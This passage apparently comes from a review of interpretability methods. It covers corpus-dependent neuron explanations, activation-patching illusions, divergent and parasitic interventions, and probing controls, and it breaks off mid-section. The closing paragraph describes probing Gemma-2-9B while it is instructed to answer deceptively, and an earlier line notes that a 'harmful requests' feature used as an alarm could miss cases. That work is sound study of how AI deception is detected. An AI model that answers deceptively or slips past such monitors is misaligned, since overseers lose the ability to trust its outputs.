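The natural remedy for errors caused by narrow corpora and extreme examples is to use more varied text and look at the full range of activations. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give two reasons why their study might avoid the BERT illusion. They chose neurons whose output weights favour a particular next word, such as "only". They also drew their 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a corpus that combines books, code, academic writing and other sources. When they checked 50 sets of top prompts, they found at least two sources in every set and three to five in 37 of them.

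The first reason is the better one because the output weights do not depend on the choice of prompts. Combining corpora can hide one of a neuron's apparent meanings. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the other cases, a top ten drawn from both corpora together would come entirely from one of them, and the neuron's apparent meaning in the other would be missed. Ranking the examples separately within each corpus avoids this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also recommends confirming an explanation on several datasets.

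Another approach is to give each neuron more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top percentile of a neuron's activations, groups them into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. A GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier researchers had marked as possibly having a single meaning received descriptions as different as "quantities" and "personal experiences". *DUNE* (2026) found a neuron in a small Gemma model that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though a single description of it had scored 0.93 in an automatic test.

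Giving a feature several descriptions makes it less likely that researchers will treat one cluster of excerpts as the feature's whole meaning. The descriptions still depend on the corpus, as the PRISM paper acknowledges. Its excerpts came from English web text, and all of them strongly activated the feature being described.

A neuron's weaker activations can suggest a different meaning from its strongest ones. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked at a Llama neuron associated mainly with science and technology news. Its typical activations came from stories about computer chips. Near the upper end of its activation range, the stories mixed technology with business, such as reports about subscription plans, and near the lower end some concerned sport or world news. A researcher who read only the top examples would have overestimated the neuron's association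 with business. All of these stories came from one news corpus with four categories, so the ranges may not hold for other text.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how activation strength affects how easily people can interpret a sparse autoencoder feature. People saw four passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and tried to find the odd one out. They succeeded 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time with the strongest activations, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Weak activations were harder to interpret, but people still did well above chance. In another test, all five passages activated the feature, four very strongly and one very weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time, so strong and weak passages often differ in recognizable ways. Top examples therefore make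 features look more coherent than they are, but for many features they are still a useful guide. Paulo and Belrose did the human task themselves, and the features came from a very small language model.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, found that features are less specific when weakly active but argued that the largest activations matter most, which would be a reason to concentrate on them. A feature's contribution to the reconstructed activation grows with how strongly the feature is active, but weak activations may be much more common. If a feature is active at 10 on one token and at 1 on a hundred others, the weak activations together contribute ten times as much as the strong one.

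Checking the full range with human raters used to be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of one large study of image neurons from $108,000 to $720, partly by choosing more carefully which images people rate.

Even a complete record of what activates a feature leaves out the inputs on which it should be active but is not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with high scores for interpretability, 82 (about 6 percent) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written passages do not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original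 examples, compared with 83 percent for genuine examples. The labels of those 82 features were therefore too broad. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might miss many harmful requests, which would be a serious problem if someone used it as an alarm.

New inputs can also differ from old ones in language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the features that were active for the same sentence in Serbian and in Russian, both written in the same script. On average, only half of the features active for either version were active for both. Some features stayed active when the language, script and wording all changed, which suggests that they track meaning. A researcher who reads only English examples cannot tell these features from the ones that clearly do not track meaning.

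Larger models still have this problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well features could classify documents. Features from a 70-billion-parameter model did better than features from an 8-billion-parameter model on text similar to the autoencoder's training data, but not significantly better on biology abstracts or The Pile.

Finally, a feature's inputs may not reveal its effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared the text that activates each feature with the text that the model tends to produce when researchers strengthen that feature. The two differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of the features studied, though in most of these cases the meanings were related. One feature, for example, was active on text about tourism and promoted the names of particular destinations. "Tourism" accurately describes that feature's inputs, but a researcher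 could not infer from this label which words the feature makes more likely.

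## How can an intervention create the effect it seems to reveal?

The inputs that activate a direction don't show what the direction does to the output, so researchers often test its effect by patching. But a patch that changes the output as predicted may have activated a pathway that the network never uses in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen through ordinary vector arithmetic.

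### Two directions that do nothing alone

Patching one sentence's activation a into another's activation b along a direction v gives b + (v·a − v·b) v. For this to change the output as intended, a and b must differ along v, because otherwise v·a − v·b is zero, and a change along v must be able to affect the output.

If the network really stores the concept along v and uses it later, v has both properties. But v can also combine two unrelated directions that have one property each:

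- A **disconnected** direction, d, separates the two sentences, but nothing later in the network depends on it. In an MLP layer, d could lie in the null space of the output matrix W₂, which means that W₂d = 0.
- A **dormant** direction, m, can change the output, but the two sentences hardly differ along it.

Suppose d and m have length one and are perpendicular, and v = (d + m)/√2. Since m·a and m·b are almost equal, they cancel, and the difference between the sentences comes from d alone:

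v·a − v·b = (d·a − d·b)/√2

The patch therefore adds ½(d·a − d·b)(d + m) to the activation. Multiplying by W₂ removes the d term, so the layer's output changes by

½(d·a − d·b) W₂m

The size of this change depends on d, and its effect on the rest of the network depends on m. Patching along d alone would do nothing because W₂d = 0, and patching along m alone would do almost nothing because the sentences barely differ along m. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two has the largest effect, so a search for the most effective direction can end up at such a mixture.

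The small copying network from their dispute with Wu and colleagues illustrates this. It multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, h₁, h₂ and h₃. It multiplies these by (0, 2, 1) and adds the results, so the output equals x. h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant because it is always zero, and h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from x′ = 5.

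| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₃ and patching the mixture of h₁ and h₂ both give an output of 5. But patching the mixture leaves h₃ at its old value of 1, and the output reaches 5 only because h₂ becomes 2, a value it never has in a normal run.

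### The test on GPT-2 Small

To look for the same effect in a language model, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS comes from causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond alike to matching interventions. It has five steps:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that might solve the task, with an intermediate variable to look for in the network.
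2. They choose two inputs, a base and a source, and run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value from the source. This gives a target answer.
3. They run the network on the base, rotate the activations of one layer into new coordinates, replace one or more coordinates with those from the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the targets as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
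5. The researcher measures how often the answers match on new pairs of inputs. This percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the researcher replaces only one coordinate, the result is a patch along a single direction v, as in the formula above.

The model was GPT-2 Small, and the task was the earlier one about John and Mary. The sentence names both people, then repeats the name of the giver, John, and the model should complete it with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but it seemed to contribute very little.

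Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Each was supposed to carry the position of the names, so patching it should make the model prefer "John". They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A reduction of 100 percent means a tie, and anything higher means the model prefers the wrong name.

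| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after subtracting its component in the null space. In the MLP, subtracting that component removed most of the patch's effect, even though the component has no effect of its own. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's confidence in the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked.

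The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so Makelov and colleagues had to approximate its null space using only the heads that copy the name. But they had another reason to trust the direction DAS learned in the residual stream. Without using DAS, they calculated the direction to which those heads' attention was most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with a typical value of about 0.03 for two random directions.

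The result for the whole MLP layer might also arise because the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the position of the names and whose effects normally cancel out. Patching a single direction would then separate two real mechanisms. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, partly because the effect was even stronger when they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

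They also argue that the necessary directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two components that exchange information. The information passes through the residual stream, so it also enters the MLP, and the neurons' activations will differ between the two kinds of sentence whether or not the layer uses the difference. The null space takes up at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's MLP layers, so some of the difference will almost certainly fall there and provide a disconnected direction. The output matrix can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later heads use, which provides a dormant direction. The argument is partly informal, and the experiments cover only two tasks. But it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two such components took part in the task, so at least some of these directions are probably illusory.

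They recommend searching in the residual stream instead. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it, so no signal can bypass the patch as it can with an MLP layer.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

The same arithmetic helps explain a puzzle about fact editing. A method called ROME changes a fact by altering the output matrix of one MLP layer from W₂ to W₂ + pqᵀ. For an activation x, this adds (q·x)p to the layer's output, so q determines how strongly the edit responds to x, and p determines what it adds. Researchers call this a rank-one edit because it only adds multiples of p.

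To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the editor chooses q so that q·x is large when the text mentions the tower, and p so that it pushes the model towards "Rome". This procedure does not require the layer to have stored the tower's location. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits worked even in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

A patch along v similarly adds a multiple of one fixed vector, W₂v, to the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to test how close the two interventions are. They first used DAS to find directions along which a patch would make the model give the wrong answer for a fact. These patches often worked, but not without their null-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

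They then looked for a one-direction intervention to match each of a set of ROME edits. An ordinary patch, which limits the size of the change, couldn't match the edits, so they allowed v to have any length and subtracted the activation's component along it. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions had very similar effects, scored by how much closer each brought the probability of the new answer to 1. Without the null-space part, the scores fell below 0.001. They also proved that, conversely, every patch of this kind has a matching rank-one edit that changes the layer's output in the same way at the patched token.

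This match explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. The experiments did not test whether related facts changed too. Such changes would be better evidence that an edit had altered the model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower and not only its answer to one prompt.

### Does null-space overlap expose an illusion?

In their reply, Wu and colleagues argue that comparing a direction with its connected part is a bad test for illusions. They apply the test to h₃, which both sides regard as the good direction in the copying network. The network's output weights are (0, 2, 1), so changes perpendicular to this vector don't affect the output. h₃, or (0, 0, 1), therefore has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the good direction as an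 illusion.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the connected part at its original length of about 0.45, although the patching formula assumes a length of one. If the researcher rescales that part to length one, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. Contrary to a footnote in the reply, rescaling therefore improves the result for h₃ rather than making it worse. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's 1.8. Neither version of the test can identify the illusory direction in this network, so the objection stands.

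The test does expose the illusion if h₁ and h₂ represent an MLP layer and h₃ represents the residual stream that bypasses it. The layer's output weights are then (0, 2), so the connected part of the illusory direction is h₂ alone, and patching h₂ leaves the output at 1. This arrangement is closer to GPT-2, where the position signal can bypass the MLP. The test's result therefore depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between components.

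Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that faithfully follows how a network's activations vary will often have a component in the null space, because nothing forces earlier layers to avoid directions that later layers ignore. In the copying network, for example, the activations always lie along the line (1, 0, 1), which is not perpendicular to the null space.

Their other main objection is to the evidence from GPT-2 Small. The model gets about 92 percent of these sentences right, but patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of its answers. In earlier work on another language model, Alpaca, they routinely got accuracies of around 85 percent with a version of DAS. They think the 4.2 percent result shows a failure to find any relevant structure. If so, there was no convincing result to call an illusion.

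They also distrust the 46.7 percent figure. If a patch lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their choice of score by arguing that several components usually share a signal. A component that reliably removes half of the logit difference cannot flip the answer alone, but three of them could.

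Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same results, with an accuracy of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Both sides therefore agree that this MLP does not carry the position signal in normal runs. They disagree about whether the patch could mislead anyone. A researcher who expects most answers to flip would reject the MLP direction immediately, but one who relies on logit differences, as many do when studying circuits, would see a single direction reduce the difference by nearly half and might well accept it.

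The factual recall experiment is more vulnerable to Wu and colleagues' criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. They were also, in effect, looking for an algorithm that always returns the source's answer, which Wu and colleagues consider trivial because it would fit any model that gives the right answer on the source. Makelov and colleagues partly concede the point about training data in their conference paper, which reports that the illusion seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Overfitting is less likely to explain the result on GPT-2 Small, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

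Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change the output through a route the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues showed that overlap with the null space does not prove that this has happened. Researchers therefore still needed a way to tell which successful patches are misleading.

### Activations outside the normal range

One possible warning sign is a patched activation unlike any that the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such activations are common. Suppose the normal activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, for any shape except a box aligned with the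 coordinate axes, swapping coordinates in every possible way will eventually produce a point outside the shape.

They also measured the effect in real models with three common methods: patching with the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and applying a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. All three produced activations that diverged from the normal ones.

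Divergence can be harmless. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output, even if 5 never normally occurs alongside the other activations. Changes in the null space are also harmless to many claims, which supports Wu and colleagues. But a change that cancels out by the final layer could still mislead a researcher who wants to know what happens in earlier layers.

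Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for normal inputs of that kind but affects the output after the intervention. Their example is a small classifier that adds up three ReLU units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. One of the units is

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This hidden unit is zero for every normal input in the example. The researcher takes the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), raises the unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two hidden units at zero. The classifier now chooses class A, as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that no real class A input activates.

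The example has one other class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the same vector to it also changes the classifier's answer from B to A, but through a unit that some real class A inputs activate. The classifier gives the same answer in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the answer cannot tell which patch took the abnormal route.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the classifier with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. A signal of 0.8 is too weak to produce class C in a normal run, but after the patch the hidden unit adds to the signal and the classifier outputs C. A researcher who tested the patch only with weaker signals would have missed this. Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and trying it in a range of contexts.

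They also tried to reduce the divergence. For each patch, they averaged the normal activations that had the intended combination of variable values, then trained DAS with a penalty for moving the patched activation away from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering intervention accuracy. In an artificial classification task, directions with less divergence also tended to work better on classes not in the training data.

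The penalty does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues left open how to tell the two kinds apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up this problem and points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so researchers have no correct answers to check a test against.

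### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS usually only rotates the activations, which assumes that the network represents each variable as a direction or flat subspace. There is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts in more complicated ways, so researchers have reason to try more flexible transformations. The transformation, called an alignment map, has to be reversible so that the researcher can swap coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

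Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task will match any algorithm for that task. The theorem also needs a few assumptions that they consider reasonable in practice. The most important are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

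These two assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variable from it. After the swap, the map can convert the result into an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output.

The theorem says that such a map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and tested them on held-out data. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike in being equal or unequal:

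(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

With linear maps, the variables for the separate comparisons became much harder to find in the network's third layer, which researchers might take as evidence about where the network performs the calculation. But with non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80 percent accuracy even on networks with random weights.

Another experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the task with two names, in which a model has to work out who receives something. Only the larger models had learned the task, but non-linear maps could match the algorithm to models of every size. The maps even reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights. These models could not do the task at all, so the maps' perfect scores cannot be evidence that the models had learned the algorithm.

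Linear maps did much better at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. For the largest model, the maps' accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. The error therefore comes from the flexibility of the fitted map as well as from the intervention.

In the task with pairs of vectors, even the non-linear maps scored only about 50 percent on the algorithm that stores the first vector. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small. Gradient descent therefore does not always find the map that the theorem guarantees.

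Researchers who use causal abstraction face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps between the network and the proposed algorithm, they may miss variables that the network represents non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is almost no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Causal abstraction does not specify how complex the map should be, so researchers need independent evidence of how the network represents information.

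### Parasite features

Using only linear maps does not completely solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can also link two causally independent directions, so that the first appears to control the second. The first, called the discriminative direction, separates inputs by some property. A large enough change along the second, called the steering direction, reliably alters the output.

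General linear maps make this easier than rotations do. After a rotation, the same direction v measures the difference between two inputs and determines which way the activation moves. An invertible linear map can use a different direction for each purpose:

b + (r·a − r·b) w

Here r measures the difference and w is the direction of movement. The only restriction is that r·w = 1. If r is a discriminative direction and s is a steering direction perpendicular to it, w can be r + λs, with λ as large as needed.

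In an invented example, sentences about a man have a value of −1 along r, and sentences about a woman have a value of +1. All the sentences have a value of −2 along s, and the model chooses a plural verb when this value is above 1. With λ = 3, patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises the value along s by 3 × 2 = 6, from −2 to 4, so the model chooses a plural verb. Patching between two sentences about men changes almost nothing because they barely differ along r.

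The paper's main theorem generalizes this. Suppose a network has a discriminative direction and a steering direction, the inputs in each class lie close together, and normal activations are far enough from the point where the output changes. Some invertible linear map will then make the network pass the test for an algorithm in which the property controls the output, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. Rotations can also find parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

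Sutter and colleagues tested this on two main tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the activations, then apply a general linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates.

In the first task, they trained a map on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model is competent at English grammar, so it should not contain such a feature. The map still gave them strong control over the verb in new sentences. Rotations had some effect but were much less consistent.

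The second task involved a feature that researchers had expected to find. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens column. Researchers had proposed in an earlier benchmark that language models might use a "carry-one" variable in the same way. If so, patching its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

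Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that the carry-one feature they found is parasitic:

- **Geometry.** They moved activations to many different points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Whether a sum involved carrying depended on one direction, and the change in the answer depended on another, perpendicular to it. When they trained the same kind of map on ordinary agreement between subjects and verbs, the two directions could line up.
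- **Ablation.** Removing the two-dimensional subspace reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12 percent on average.
- **Other changes to the answer.** They trained new maps to make the carry signal change the answer by every number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each worked at least 96.6 percent of the time.

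The last reason is the most convincing. A real carry-one variable should change the answer by 10, not 7. If researchers can make the signal change the answer by either amount, their success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the signal to carry. The ablation result is less conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

These findings answer Wu and colleagues' objection because they do not depend on the null space. The discriminative direction may represent something the model uses in other tasks, and the steering direction may be active in normal runs. The two need not be perpendicular. Sutter and colleagues instead object that the method accepts almost any pair of directions that meets their conditions, whether or not the network connects them. A positive result therefore provides little evidence that the network does connect them.

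Parasite features can also be hard to detect by looking for divergent activations, because the patched activation may be normal for the network but not for that input. In the gender example, the patch could move the activation for a sentence about one man to a point where activations for sentences with plural subjects normally lie.

Sutter and colleagues know of no other study that used their kind of map, and rotations failed to find the carry-one feature. Their experiments are therefore a warning about more flexible linear maps but do not show that earlier findings made with rotations are wrong. The researchers also found no simple test for parasitism that works in every case. The ablation test, for example, makes no sense for the gender task, because the model never performs that task.

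Finding a parasitic carry-one feature does not prove that Llama-3.1-8B lacks a real one. The model might represent carrying non-linearly, in which case a rotation or a linear map could miss it.

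## When does a probe find information the network does not use?

A probe can perform a calculation that the network does not, as the alignment maps did when they matched an algorithm to networks with random weights. Probing can also mislead when the network has computed the label but later layers do not use it. Researchers can detect the probe's own contribution by changing the probe, the labels or the network's weights. They have to intervene on the network or train one on a task for which the information is useless to find out whether later layers use the information.

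### Probes that do the work themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check on how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. A probe can do well on this task by memorizing each word's usual part of speech. If "dog" is nearly always a noun in the training data, a probe that can identify the word "dog" from ELMo's activations can predict "noun" whether or not ELMo represents parts of speech.

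"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduces a control task to measure how much a probe can memorize. The task assigns each distinct word a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech categories as the real task. A word keeps its label in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

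| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

For every 1,000 words, the large hidden-layer probe gets one more part of speech right than the linear probe, but it also gets 216 more random labels right. Its advantage on parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds grammatical information that a linear probe misses. Even the linear probe gets 71 percent of the random labels right.

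Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because a word's identity is easier to read there.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized the real labels, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to the control task itself, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task, so the control tests only memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traced the contradiction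 to the assumption that success on random labels depends only on the probe. Those labels are also easier to learn when the network's activations clearly identify words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring instead how many bits are needed to transmit the labels with the help of the activations. This measure penalizes probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule.

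Researchers still use control tasks, and the best ones target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a success above a failure. All 50 real probes outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position alone cannot explain.

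### How a random network can pass

Another control keeps the probe and the labels but replaces the trained network with one with random weights. Probes often do better than guessing on such networks. For example, one probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from an untrained BERT more accurately than guessing would.

An untrained network gives each word a random vector, but the vector still identifies the word because it is the same every time. Random layers then mix the vectors without erasing their differences, because multiplying two different vectors by a large random matrix almost never makes them identical. More generally, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models give different inputs different representations. Hewitt and Liang had earlier pointed out that if activations preserve the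 whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Random layers can even make a property easier to decode. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can calculate this label from x and y. But if a random neuron happens to compute ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, a linear probe can use

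x + y − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

This gives the right label in all four cases. A layer with thousands of random neurons probably contains some that a probe can combine in a similar way, so researchers who use only linear probes still need a random baseline.

The informative figure is how much better a probe performs on the trained network than on one with random weights. *Pole or Vector?* (2026) probed how language models handle compound verbs in Bangla and found that pretrained models significantly outperformed copies with random weights, so training had made the distinction easier to read. Barez and colleagues similarly treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. Neither comparison tests whether the network uses the information.

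### Information that plays no part in the output

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of a model that encodes the right answer but whose choice never depends on it. The model has to choose between two answers, and Z is 0 or 1 depending on which is right. Its last activation equals Z, and its scores for the two answers are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always chooses the first answer. A probe on the last activation identifies the right answer every time, even when the model chooses the wrong one.

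In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can find information that trained networks do not need for their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help because it never varied. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large dataset with mixed tenses.

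| Network | Probe accuracy after mixed-tense training | After past-tense training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The probes could decode tense about equally well whether or not it might have been useful in training.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for the simpler network dropped to about 61 percent, but it was still the same after mixed-tense training as after past-tense training.

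The automatic method of identifying tense agreed with the standard labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have remained in the past-tense data. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted a c later in some strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the c had nothing to do with the task. Networks with fewer dimensions retained less of this information.

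These older results come from networks much smaller than current language models, but the explanation applies more widely. Training rewards a network for the right output and doesn't necessarily penalize it for carrying other information. Transformers may be especially prone to carrying unused information because their layers only add to the residual stream.

More recent studies have also found decodable but inactive information in transformers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that, during training, probes can read internal representations before edits along the probe's direction start to affect the answer.

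### Removing the information

If a network uses a property, removing it from the activations should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) based a test on this idea in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how well it still predicted words.

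BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so its accuracy started at about 94 percent. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions from the 768 available.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
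| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that BERT uses that information, because removing random directions did far less damage. But BERT predicted words just as well without the information about where phrases start, even though a probe could decode it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property, although six is too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

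The last row shows how removal can mislead. Removing the directions for grammatical relations lowered word accuracy by 87 points, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that this information is important for predicting words. But removing 738 random directions lowered it by almost 82 points, so nearly all of the damage could come from losing so many dimensions. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, both kinds of removal left it with 4.7 percent accuracy, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the information.

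Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy fully recovered for most properties but reached only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so in that case the procedure had removed other information too.

Researchers can also be misled when removing a property does not hurt the network's performance. The procedure only stops linear probes from finding the property, so the network might still use a non-linear trace of it. It might also have used the property in an earlier layer, which Elazar and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the phrase result.

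### Which part of a probe's direction matters?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the causally important parts of a single probe. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took an existing probe direction that ranked true statements above false ones 98 percent of the time and broke it down using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features.

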